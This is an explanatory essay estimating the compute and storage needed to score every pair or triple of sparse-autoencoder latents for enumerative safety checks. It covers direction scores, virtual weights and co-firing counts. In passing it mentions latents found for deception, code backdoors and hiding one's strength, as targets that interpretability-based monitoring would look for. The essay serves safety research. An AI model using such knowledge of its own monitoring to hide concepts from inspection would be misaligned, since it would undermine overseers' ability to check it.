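# The compute and storage cost of analysing every pair and triple of features in a large dictionary

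## How many pairs and triples are there, and why would anyone check them all?

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model passes a list of a few thousand numbers, called the activation vector, to later layers. The vector is hard to interpret because a single number in it often responds to several unrelated things. To make these vectors readable, researchers train a second, much simpler network on them, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set, its dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a strength on each token, called its activation, which is nearly always zero. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept, which they call a feature, such as the Golden Gate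 Bridge or a bug in computer code.

Dictionaries have far more entries than the vector has numbers because of superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions overlap, but this works because only a few features are present at once.

Three numbers describe an SAE for the purpose of counting costs: n, the number of latents in the dictionary; d, the length of the activation vector; and k, the number of latents active on one token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, build theirs from an encoder and a decoder:

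z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation vector and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows and d columns, so multiplying by it gives n numbers, one per latent. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, which gives z, the list of activations. The decoder matrix W_dec has n columns, each of length d, and column i is the direction of latent i. The decoder adds up the k active directions, each multiplied by its activation, to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to shrink the squared distance between x and x̂.

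*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, uses an older method. Its encoder sets negative numbers to zero instead of keeping a fixed number of the largest activations, and a penalty on the size of the activations pushes most of them to zero. The number of active latents varies from token to token, so k is an average here. It was below 300 for dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents.

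### The case for checking everything

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggests that checking every feature might help support the claims that safety calls for, such as that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users. Machine learning mostly deals with averages over a known range of inputs, which can't support such claims because the model may fail on an input that nobody tried. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over". One would go through the features and show that none of them takes part in the forbidden behaviour, whatever the input. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

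This exhaustive checking is usually called enumerative safety, a term that Charbel-Raphaël credits to the researcher Neel Nanda in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. Templeton and colleagues did not attempt it even for single latents, and write that their dictionaries contain too many features to inspect exhaustively. Instead, they gave the model prompts on particular topics and looked at which latents fired most strongly. They found latents for deception, backdoors in code and biological weapons. They also warn against reading much into such findings, since a model can represent the concept of lying without itself lying.

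The essay's main objection is that even finding every feature on the list harmless would show little about whether a model is safe, because the danger of single features is a poor guide to the danger of their combinations. For example, a latent that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, similarly argues that the risk often comes from high-level abilities rather than from any one feature.

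The Anthropic experiments give some idea of how ordinary features combine. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it answered "Sacramento". When they switched latents off to see which ones mattered for that answer, the top five were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. None of the five is for Sacramento. This method measures each latent's own contribution and doesn't test whether two of them together have an effect that neither has alone. They also found a latent for biding one's time and hiding one's strength, which fires on stories of patient revenge, and several latents that fire when a user asks the model about itself. Each is unremarkable alone, but if they often fired together, that would at least be worth examining. Some of the paper's questions for future work have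 this form, such as which features are active on the tokens where the model refers to itself.

One response is to check the pairs as well, and then the triples. The sceptics do not recommend this. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* treats the step from single parts to sets of parts as a reason to give up on enumeration, because going through all sets of neurons is "totally computationally intractable". That is surely right for all sets. It is less obvious for sets of two or three, which are few enough that checking them all may be practical, and we can calculate the compute and storage required. However, the argument from atoms and molecules also applies to sets larger than three, and the Sacramento answer already depended on five latents.

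Olah hoped for a method that takes less work than brute force. He argues that if there are too many features to understand, they must have some organisation of their own, for instance in families that vary along one or two properties, so that people can study the families instead of the members. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël's essay, concedes that complete understanding down to the level of neurons is neither likely nor desirable, but argues that it may be unnecessary. An engineer can show that a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because the small scale affects the large one only through a few well-understood quantities. If networks separate in the same way, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, only a couple of such behaviours would be active on any token, and checking for them would take little work. The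 reply offers this as a plausible story and explicitly not as a prediction. Nobody has shown that the story is true, but if it is, most pairs would never need checking.

### Is there a complete list to check?

Enumeration also assumes that the dictionary contains all the features, which the people who built the largest dictionaries doubt. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They have no estimate of the true number and say they wouldn't know how to tell when they had reached it. They expect that finding all the features with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did. Reconstruction errors also suggest that features are missing. Their reconstructions account for at least 65% of the variation in the activation vectors, so up to 35% may lie outside the dictionary. When Gao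 and colleagues replaced the real vectors in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A larger dictionary does not necessarily describe the model better. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with enough latents can give every possible vector its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, without finding any structure. Even in much smaller dictionaries, SAEs may split one feature of the network into several latents, which is one of the failures Shi and colleagues list. The number of pairs therefore depends on the dictionary and only loosely reflects the model. Suppose a model represents ten languages and ten kinds of document. A small dictionary might have twenty latents, one for each language and each kind of document, and "French contract" would be a pair. A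 larger one might have a hundred latents, one for each combination, and "French contract" would be a single latent.

Good scores on the usual tests also don't show that a dictionary has found the network's real features. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several of these tests. Such doubts have changed what people work on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had turned from trying to understand models completely to narrower goals that it could test on existing models.

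So checking every pair in an incomplete dictionary cannot establish the "never" that Olah wanted. It might still find something bad that a targeted search would miss, and whether it is worth trying depends a good deal on how much compute and storage it needs.

### Counting the combinations

To pick a pair, choose a first latent in n ways and a second in n − 1 ways. This counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the number of pairs is

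n(n − 1)/2.

For triples there are n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered choices, and each set of three turns up in six orders, so the number of triples is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6.

When a dictionary has millions of features, the number of pairs is almost exactly n²/2 and the number of triples is almost exactly n³/6, where n is the number of features. Doubling the dictionary multiplies the pairs by four and the triples by eight. There are (n − 2)/3 triples for every pair, which is hundreds of thousands or millions for a large dictionary.

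The formulas assume that order doesn't matter. Some measures are directional, such as how often latent B fires when A does, and these need a table of pairs with twice as many entries. The formulas also assume a single dictionary. Anthropic and OpenAI each trained on one layer, Anthropic halfway through its model and OpenAI five-sixths of the way through. Counting combinations across ten layers, with a dictionary of the same size at each, would give about a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many triples.

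Anthropic and OpenAI both count a latent as dead if it never activates over a sample of 10 million tokens, and in large dictionaries most latents can be dead. The first three columns of figures below cover each full dictionary, and the last two cover only the live latents. The dictionaries with 1, 4 and 34 million latents are Anthropic's, for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the one with 16 million is OpenAI's, for GPT-4.

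| Dictionary (2024) | Pairs | Triples | Dead | Alive | Pairs alive | Triples alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1 million | 5.0×10^11 | 1.7×10^17 | 2% | 0.98 million | 4.8×10^11 | 1.6×10^17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4 million | 8.0×10^12 | 1.1×10^19 | 35% | 2.6 million | 3.4×10^12 | 2.9×10^18 |
| GPT-4, 16 million | 1.3×10^14 | 6.8×10^20 | 7% | 14.9 million | 1.1×10^14 | 5.5×10^20 |
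| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million | 5.8×10^14 | 6.6×10^21 | 65% | 12 million | 7.2×10^13 | 2.9×10^20 |

These counts use rounded sizes. The 34 million dictionary has exactly 33,554,432 latents, which gives 5.6×10^14 pairs, but the difference is too small to affect anything that follows. It is probably still the largest dictionary published, though a larger one may have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

Dropping dead latents greatly reduces the number of pairs and triples to check. In Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary, it leaves about a third of the latents, but only an eighth of the pairs (7.2×10^13, down from 5.8×10^14) and about a twenty-third of the triples. OpenAI's dictionary is less than half the size but has more live latents because of how it was trained. Gao and colleagues start the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and add a training term that uses dead latents to reconstruct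 what the live ones miss. Without such measures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. Better training therefore makes dropping dead latents less useful, since it leaves more live latents per dictionary and so more pairs to check.

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the sample. A latent that fires at random, once in 20 million tokens on average, has about a 60% chance of staying silent through 10 million tokens, and it would then count as dead. Discarding dead latents could remove some that matter to someone looking for rare and bad behaviour.

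### A reference case, and the units of cost

Published dictionaries don't come with all the figures that a cost estimate needs. Anthropic, for one, doesn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. The estimates that follow therefore use an assumed reference case in round numbers, which does not describe any real system:

- a dictionary of n = 4 million latents, all of them alive, with d = 4,096 and k = 100
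- a model of 10^11 parameters (the learned numbers that make up the network), whose training took about 2×10^25 FLOP

This gives 8×10^12 pairs and 1.07×10^19 triples.

The unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model mostly multiplies vectors by matrices of parameters, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass (running the model once over some text, without training it) therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, but it is good enough to the nearest power of ten. In the reference case, a forward pass takes 2×10^11 FLOP per token.

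A number usually takes two or four bytes to store. At two bytes per number, the directions of the reference dictionary take up about 33 gigabytes, which is easy to store. A table with one byte for each pair needs 8 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks, while one byte for each triple takes 10.7 million terabytes.

If the compute used to train the model were divided equally among all pairs, each pair would get 2.5×10^12 FLOP, enough to run the model over about twelve tokens. Divided among all triples, it would give each about 2 million FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of what the model uses on one token. Whether either amount is generous depends on what it means to score a pair, and people use the phrase for three different operations. The first compares the directions of the two latents, which requires only the dictionary's weights. The second runs the model and the SAE over a large body of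 text and counts the tokens on which both latents fire. The third changes both latents while the model runs and measures how far the effect on its behaviour differs from the sum of their separate effects.

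## What does it cost to compare the directions of every pair?

Comparing directions doesn't require running the model or choosing any text. The usual score is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two directions number by number and adding up the results. If every direction has length 1, this score is called cosine similarity, and it is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

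The dot product measures how much one latent leaks into a reading of another. Suppose an activation vector x is exactly the sum of the directions w_1, w_2, … w_n, each multiplied by its activation z_1, z_2, … z_n. The simplest way to read latent i from x is to take the dot product of x with w_i, which gives

w_i · x = z_i + Σ_(j≠i) z_j (w_i · w_j).

The first term is the activation of latent i. The rest is interference from the other active latents, each weighted by its overlap with latent i. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes this interference as a reason why reading off the latents is hard even with a perfect dictionary. When n is larger than d, some pairs must overlap, because at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. In the reference case, 4 million directions share 4,096 dimensions, so most pairs overlap a little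 by chance. A high score can mean that two latents represent similar concepts, or that the SAE has split one feature in two.

### One matrix product

The directions are the columns of the decoder matrix W_dec, so a single matrix product gives every score at once:

G = W_decᵀ W_dec.

Here W_decᵀ is the transpose of the decoder (its rows and columns swapped), and the number in row i and column j of G is the dot product of latents i and j. Each dot product takes d multiplications and about as many additions, or 2d FLOP. G has n² entries, so computing all of them takes 2n²d FLOP. But G is symmetric, because the order of the two latents doesn't matter, so it is enough to compute half of it, which takes n²d FLOP.

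For the reference case this is (4×10^6)² × 4,096, or about 6.6×10^16 FLOP. A GPU, the kind of processor on which companies train language models, would finish in 164 seconds at a sustained 4×10^14 FLOP per second. Current GPUs are faster than that. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports timings for matrix products with one side of 4,096, at two bytes per number. NVIDIA's standard library reached 5.0 to 5.6×10^14 FLOP per second on an H100 and 1.4 to 1.6×10^15 on the newer B200. At the B200's speed, the reference case would take about 45 seconds.

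The reference model would use the same amount of compute to process about 330,000 tokens, roughly the length of two or three novels. Comparing every pair in a dictionary of 34 million latents takes 72 times as much compute, or 4.7×10^18 FLOP if d stays at 4,096. This would take a little over three hours on the slower GPU and under an hour on a B200.

### Storing the scores

Storage is more of a problem. At two bytes per score, a table of the 8×10^12 pairs in the reference case takes up 16 terabytes, while the decoder takes up 33 gigabytes. For 34 million latents, the table grows to about 1,200 terabytes and the decoder to 279 gigabytes. The table grows with the square of n and the decoder only in proportion to n, so the table is n/(2d) times as large: about 490 times in the first case and 4,150 times in the second.

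However, the whole table is rarely needed at once, so the standard approach is to compute the product in tiles. Splitting the 4 million latents into 100 groups of 40,000 gives tiles of 1.6 billion scores, each comparing two groups. After each tile, the program saves the scores of interest and overwrites the rest with the next tile. One tile occupies 3.2 gigabytes and takes a thirtieth of a second to compute at the slower rate. Because the table is symmetric, 5,050 tiles cover every pair.

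Which results to keep depends on the purpose. Storing the 100 highest-scoring partners of each latent takes 2.4 gigabytes, with four bytes for each partner's number and two for the score. Storing only a count of how many pairs fall into each range of scores takes almost no space. Both options still require comparing every pair, so they reduce storage but not compute.

Moving the scores adds little time as long as they stay on the GPU. NVIDIA lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so writing all 16 terabytes to memory, tile by tile, takes about five seconds, and reading them back takes another five. Saving them to a solid-state drive that accepts 5 gigabytes per second would take 53 minutes, about twenty times as long as computing them.

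### The decoder as an exact copy of the table

The table also contains far less information than its size suggests. Column j of G is

W_decᵀ w_j = w_j1 r_1 + w_j2 r_2 + … + w_jd r_d,

where w_j1 to w_jd are the d numbers in the direction of latent j, and r_1 to r_d are the d rows of the decoder, each a list of n numbers. The same d lists therefore generate every column of the table, and only the multipliers change from one column to the next. In the language of linear algebra, the table has rank at most d. Of the 4 million columns in the reference case, no more than 4,096 can be independent of one another.

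So the decoder is already an exact compressed copy of the table, unlike the low-rank approximations that people fit to other kinds of tables. Recomputing a score from its two directions takes 2d FLOP, or 8,192 in the reference case. An exact copy can't be much smaller than the decoder, because the full set of scores determines the directions except for a rotation or reflection applied to all of them together.

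Storing the table therefore only makes lookup slightly faster. Recomputing all 4 million scores for one latent means reading the whole decoder once, which takes about 10 milliseconds from the memory of an H100. Reading the 8 megabytes of stored scores from the solid-state drive takes about 1.6 milliseconds, plus the delay in finding them. The table thus saves less than 10 milliseconds per latent and takes up 16 terabytes of disk, or 32 if each latent's scores are stored together. Keeping the table in GPU memory would make lookups faster, but its 16 terabytes would fill 56 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, which NVIDIA lists at 288 gigabytes each, while the decoder fits easily on one.

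### Latents in different layers

Comparing latents across layers, rather than within a single dictionary, needs a slightly different score because each latent has two directions. Its decoder column is what it adds to the reconstruction, and its encoder row determines which activation vectors switch it on. The dot product of an earlier latent's decoder direction with a later latent's encoder direction shows whether the earlier latent could help to switch on the later one.

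This works because each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A later layer therefore receives whatever an earlier layer added, unless something in between has cancelled it. The dot product is the amount that one unit of the earlier latent's activation contributes to the later latent's input through the residual stream. Researchers call it a virtual weight because it acts like the weight of a direct connection between the two latents, which the network doesn't explicitly have.

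The table of virtual weights between two layers is the later encoder times the earlier decoder. It isn't symmetric, so computing it takes the full 2n²d FLOP. With reference-sized dictionaries in both layers, that is 1.3×10^17 FLOP, or five and a half minutes at the slower rate. Storing the table would take 32 terabytes. Its rank is again at most d, by the same argument. Ten layers make 45 pairs, which would take about four hours on one GPU.

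In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this kind of score with cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. These transcoders predict the output of the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Each latent reads from one layer and writes to all the later ones, so its virtual weight to a later latent uses the sum of its decoder directions for the layers in between. Their largest transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million latents across all layers, which makes up to 4.5×10^14 pairs of an earlier and a later latent.

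### What the weights leave out

Ameisen and colleagues describe three routes by which one latent can influence another, and a virtual weight covers only one of them. The second route goes through attention, the part of a layer that carries information between tokens. How much it carries depends on the text, so no fixed number can describe it. The third goes through intermediate latents, each of which is inactive below a threshold, so the effect of a chain of latents also depends on what else is active.

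Direction scores also don't measure whether two latents ever fire together. With millions of latents sharing one residual stream, two unrelated latents can have a large virtual weight by accident. That weight has no effect, because the two are never active together. In a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a latent that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights led to latents with no clear connection to games.

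Their remedy was to multiply each virtual weight V_ij, from latent i to latent j, by a measure of how strongly the two latents fire together. Writing a_i and a_j for the activations and E for the average over a large body of text, the corrected score is

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j].

Many more of the game latent's connections made sense when sorted by this score. Another latent for names of games and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated latents dropped out. However, some pairs with tiny virtual weights got high scores, so the ranking depended heavily on the firing statistics and less on the weights. The correction also requires running the model over text, and avoiding that is the main advantage of direction scores.

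In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give better evidence that large virtual weights can mislead. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out all the virtual weights between its input tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million numbers in total. This is a small-scale example of the growth from decoder to table. The largest weight from the input token "IN" to any output was for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Every time that weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

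Large virtual weights are sometimes meaningful. For a latent that fires on Chinese text, the largest ones pointed to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But to tell meaningful large weights from misleading ones, Turner, Wu and Batson had to estimate each weight's effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect then raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3. Removing the same number of weights by size alone raised it far more.

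*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) objects that explaining latents by the text on which they fire is only correlational. It proposes predicting their role from the weights, without any dataset, then testing the prediction by switching latents off. Weights also cover latents that hardly ever fire. This matters for safety, because two latents that never fire together in a sample of ordinary text might do so on an input designed to make the model misbehave. A firing count would give that pair a zero, while its virtual weight would still be in the table. However, the table would also contain a great many accidental weights, and there is no way to tell which is which from the weights alone.

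### Two studies that built such tables

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, scored every pair of latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Each layer had an SAE with 24,576 latents, so the 11 pairs of adjacent layers gave about 6.6 billion pairs of latents. They first tried the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which they call fast and easy. With d = 768, all the scores together take 10^13 FLOP, a fraction of a second on a GPU. They dropped this measure after early results were not promising. They suggest that the meaning of a direction may drift from layer to layer, and point out that the measure ignores the data passing through the model. They compared decoder directions only with each other, so this was not quite a test of virtual weights.

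The researchers instead used four measures of how closely two latents' activations match over 10 million tokens. One was the ordinary correlation between the activations. Another was the number of tokens on which both latents were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. With these measures, they found connections that people could understand. A latent for panic reappeared in slightly different forms through the first six layers, and a latent for Estonia in one layer fired almost only when two latents for Baltic places had fired in the layer before. But when the researchers switched off earlier latents, the size of the effect on later ones was only weakly related to correlation.

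Balcells and colleagues set every score below 0.1 to zero, and the four tables for each of the 11 pairs of layers came to about 100 gigabytes. Storing these scores made more sense than storing direction scores, because they cannot be recovered exactly from a decoder. Recomputing one would have required the activations. The 3 trillion activations were too many to keep, so the team added up the statistics one batch of text at a time.

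The second study is much smaller, but it still calls the full table infeasible. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) selected 2,048 of the 24,576 latents in one of the same GPT-2 dictionaries. For each latent, they built a graph of the 30 tokens that appear most often near its strong activations, with lines between tokens that appear together. They then scored the similarity of every pair of graphs with a formula called a graph kernel and sorted the latents into ten clusters.

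They also clustered the latents by decoder direction for comparison, and tested whether latents in the same cluster respond to the same type of character, such as letters or punctuation. With decoder directions, 75.4% of latents matched the majority type of their cluster. But all ten clusters had the same majority type (punctuation, digits and spaces), so 75.4% is the share of such latents in the sample, and putting every latent in one cluster would have scored just as well. The graph kernel scored only slightly better, at 76.0%. Plain token counts scored 85.4%, though the labels come from those same tokens. The test is crude, because directions might group latents well by meaning and still fail it.

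Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues write that a single CPU can manage the table of scores for 2,048 latents. They expect the table to become infeasible in both time and memory for all 24,576 latents, or for the 131,072 in some larger dictionaries (Gao and colleagues also trained one this size for GPT-2 small). But at four bytes per score, even with each pair's score stored twice, the two larger tables take up 2.4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and 69 gigabytes, which fits on a server. Balcells and colleagues had already filled 44 tables for 24,576 latents.

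Time does not appear to be an obstacle either. The kernel, as the paper describes it, sorts the tokens in each graph into 64 bins, adjusts the bins three times to account for neighbouring tokens, and counts the tokens in each bin. This gives each latent a list of 64 numbers, and the score for two latents is the rescaled dot product of their lists. Scoring every pair of 131,072 latents takes about 10^12 FLOP, or seconds on a good CPU. Drawing the graphs takes longer, but that work grows only linearly with the number of latents.

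The time and memory needed probably depend mainly on how the program handles the table. If it goes through the pairs one by one in Python, which is slow for this kind of work, and takes 10 microseconds for each, the 8.6 billion pairs of the larger dictionary take about a day. The step before clustering could be more demanding. It places the latents on a two-dimensional map using kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in the table. A general-purpose routine that finds all the directions needs several times n³ FLOP, or more than 2×10^15 for the larger dictionary. It may also hold several copies of the table, each taking 137 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. This could well be too much for a single machine.

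None of this is necessary for the kernel in the paper. The map needs only the two main directions of variation, and the table has rank at most 64 because every score is a dot product of two lists of 64 numbers. Scaling each list to length 1 and running ordinary principal component analysis on the lists gives the same map without forming the table. The lists for 131,072 latents take up 34 megabytes. This method is exact and uses fewer resources than the approximate methods the paper suggests for larger dictionaries. It wouldn't work for a measure that can't be reduced to a short list of numbers per latent.

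## What does it cost to count which features fire together?

Co-firing counts generally can't be reduced to a short list of numbers per latent. The co-firing count of two latents is the number of tokens on which both are active, so it depends on the text as well as on the weights. The direction score doesn't reliably predict it either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that selects its active latents one at a time, each to reconstruct part of what the earlier ones left over. Its dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as the latents don't activate on the same input. Such a pair would have a cosine similarity near 1 and a co-firing count of zero.

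Counting needs a rule for when a latent fires. In the reference case, a latent fires when its activation is non-zero, which is true of exactly 100 latents on every token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by giving each latent a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as before. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted co-firing in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. In GPT-2 small, they ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise. In Gemma, they also had to leave out special tokens such as the start-of-text token, which made many latents appear strongly related.

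### Two ways to get the same counts

Suppose the sample has T = 10^10 tokens. This is a realistic size, since the SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained on 8 billion. Let Z be a table with one row per token and one column per latent, with a 1 wherever the latent fires and a 0 everywhere else. The co-firing count of latents i and j is then

c_ij = Z_1i Z_1j + Z_2i Z_2j + … + Z_Ti Z_Tj.

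Each latent has a column in the matrix Z, with a 1 for every token it fires on and a 0 for every other token. The dot product of two columns is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, and a single matrix product, C = ZᵀZ, gives this count for every pair. The calculation has the same form as the table of direction scores, except that each latent is represented by a column of 10^10 zeros and ones instead of a direction of 4,096 numbers.

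Computing C as an ordinary matrix product takes one multiplication and one addition for every pair on every token. With 8×10^12 pairs, this dense counting takes 1.6×10^23 FLOP, or nearly 13 years on one GPU at 4×10^14 FLOP per second.

Almost all of that work is multiplying by zero. Sparse counting skips it and produces exactly the same counts by starting from the list of latents that are active on each token. If only latents 3, 17 and 52 are active, the program adds 1 to the counts for (3, 17), (3, 52) and (17, 52). With k = 100, there are k(k − 1)/2 = 4,950 pairs to update per token, compared with 8×10^12 pairs in the dictionary. Over 10^10 tokens, this makes 5×10^13 updates.

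In SAEs such as Anthropic's, where the number of active latents, k, varies from token to token, the work depends on the average of k² as well as the average of k. If half the tokens had 50 active latents and half had 150, sparse counting would take about 25% more updates than if every token had 100.

An update takes much longer than a FLOP because it changes a number at an unpredictable place in memory, whereas GPUs are built for the orderly work of multiplying matrices. If we assume that a server makes roughly a billion updates per second, the GPU performs 400,000 FLOP in the time of one update. At that rate, sparse counting still takes only about 14 hours on one server, 8,000 times faster than dense counting on one GPU. The table of counts is too large for the memory of most servers, but the program can go through the data several times and fill a different part of the table each time.

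### Running the model costs more than counting

Before counting starts, the model has to process the text. At 2×10^11 FLOP per token, this takes 2×10^21 FLOP, or 58 days on one GPU. The SAE's encoder then compares each activation vector with all 4 million latents. For n latents and activation vectors of dimension d, this takes 2·n·d FLOP per token, or 3.3×10^20 FLOP in total.

| Step, for 10^10 tokens | Operations | Time |
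|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 2×10^21 FLOP | 58 days on one GPU |
| Run the SAE encoder | 3.3×10^20 FLOP | 9.5 days on one GPU |
| Count pairs, sparse | 5×10^13 updates | 14 hours on one server |
| Count pairs, dense | 1.6×10^23 FLOP | 12.7 years on one GPU |

With sparse counting, nearly all the compute goes into obtaining the activations. A thousand GPUs would produce them in about an hour and a half. If the dictionary belongs to a layer halfway through the model, the program can stop each forward pass there and save nearly half of that compute.

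It is better to count after the SAE has finished training, because the latents keep changing until then and early counts would describe latents that no longer exist. Saving the activation vectors during training would avoid running the model on billions of tokens again, since only the finished encoder would have to process them. But at two bytes per number, the vectors for 10^10 tokens take up 82 terabytes, so running the model again may be simpler.

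### Storing the firings instead of the counts

The record of which latents fire on which tokens is smaller than the table of pair counts made from it. Each token has 100 active latents, and the record uses four bytes for each latent's number and two for its activation. For 10^10 tokens, the record takes up 6 terabytes. A table with a four-byte count for each of the 8×10^12 pairs takes up 32 terabytes.

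Storing only the non-zero activations saves a great deal of space. Balcells and colleagues found 3 trillion activations too many to keep, but most of these were zeros, since 3 trillion is roughly the number of tokens in their sample times the number of latents across all twelve layers. Clarke and colleagues found about 30 active latents per token in the larger dictionaries they tested for one layer of GPT-2 small. If the other layers were similar, the non-zero activations would have taken up only about 22 gigabytes.

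Sorting the same record by latent instead of by token gives a list, for each latent, of the tokens on which it fires. In the reference case, an average list has 250,000 entries, and at five bytes per token number, all the lists together take up 5 terabytes. To find the co-firing count of two latents, a program goes through their lists side by side and counts the tokens that appear in both. For two average lists, this takes at most 500,000 steps, or about a millisecond including the time to read the lists from a solid-state drive.

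Token lists work well for checking particular pairs, but checking all 8×10^12 pairs at one millisecond each would take about 250 years. Comparing one latent with all the others is better done with both versions of the record. The program looks up the 250,000 tokens in the latent's list, reads which other latents fire on each token, and adds up the results. This takes 25 million updates and probably less than a second.

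Both versions together take up 11 terabytes, about a third of the space of the full table. They also show where two latents fired together, while the table gives only the count. Someone judging whether a pair is worrying would want to read those passages. The same method with three lists gives the count for any chosen triple. The table is better only when someone needs many counts very quickly. Finding the highest counts overall doesn't require storing the table, since a program can compute the counts in tiles, as with direction scores.

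### Pairs on different tokens

Two latents can be related without firing on the same token. In a fraudulent email, a latent for bank accounts might fire on "account" and a latent for urgency on "immediately", several tokens away. To catch such pairs, researchers count two latents as co-firing if both fire in the same stretch of text.

Sparse counting takes about 100 times as many updates if it includes every pair of latents that fire in the same 100-token context, rather than only those that fire on the same token. With 100 latents firing on each token, the context contains 10,000 firings, which form about 5×10^7 pairs. Counting only pairs on the same token gives 100 × 4,950, or about 5×10^5. The ratio grows in proportion to the length of the context. Processing the 10^10 tokens this way takes 5×10^15 updates, or 58 days on the server. This is an upper limit, because a latent that fires on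 several tokens of a context needs counting only once.

Dense counting now takes less compute because its table Z needs only one row per context. With contexts of 100 tokens, Z has 10^8 rows instead of 10^10, so the matrix product takes 1.6×10^21 FLOP, or 46 days on one GPU. Sparse counting takes about as long. With contexts of 1,000 tokens, dense counting takes less than five days, while sparse counting could take up to a year and a half.

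At the speeds assumed here, dense counting is faster when more than about one in 450 latents are active in each row of Z. In the reference case, one in 40,000 is active on a single token, so dense counting is slower.

Published studies of co-firing across tokens are far on the dense side because their dictionaries are small. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted co-firing within blocks of 256 tokens for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,000 latents. An average token had 41 active latents, so one block could have up to 10,500 firings. They used at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents, so the matrix product would take a fraction of a second on a GPU.

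Li and colleagues then grouped the latents by how often they fired together and found that the groups also lay close together in direction. One group was mostly active on code and mathematics. A simple classifier predicted a latent's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the groups were very broad (the main examples had only two or three), so the result does not mean that directions can predict how often a particular pair fires together.

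Whether two latents count as firing together also depends on the length of text considered. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds separate co-firing graphs for the sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of textbooks. Latents that fire in the same sentence may be parts of one statement, but over a whole chapter they may have only a subject in common. A search for dangerous combinations would probably need to use several lengths, since nobody knows in advance how far apart the parts will be.

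### The text runs out before the compute

A count is useful only if one can tell whether it is higher than chance. If latents i and j fire independently on shares p_i and p_j of the tokens, they should meet about

T × p_i × p_j

times. In the reference case, the average share is k/n, or one token in 40,000. Two independent latents with this firing rate meet about 6 times in 10^10 tokens, even though each fires 250,000 times.

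That is too few to judge most pairs. Counts vary by chance, and with 8×10^12 pairs, even very unlikely counts will turn up. Suppose all the latents were independent and fired at the average rate. For fewer than one pair to look related by chance, the cut-off would have to be firing together 33 times, more than five times the number expected for a pair. A pair that really fired together twice as often as chance would nearly always fall below that cut-off. Pairs that fire together less often than chance are even harder to identify, because about 15 billion independent pairs would never fire together.

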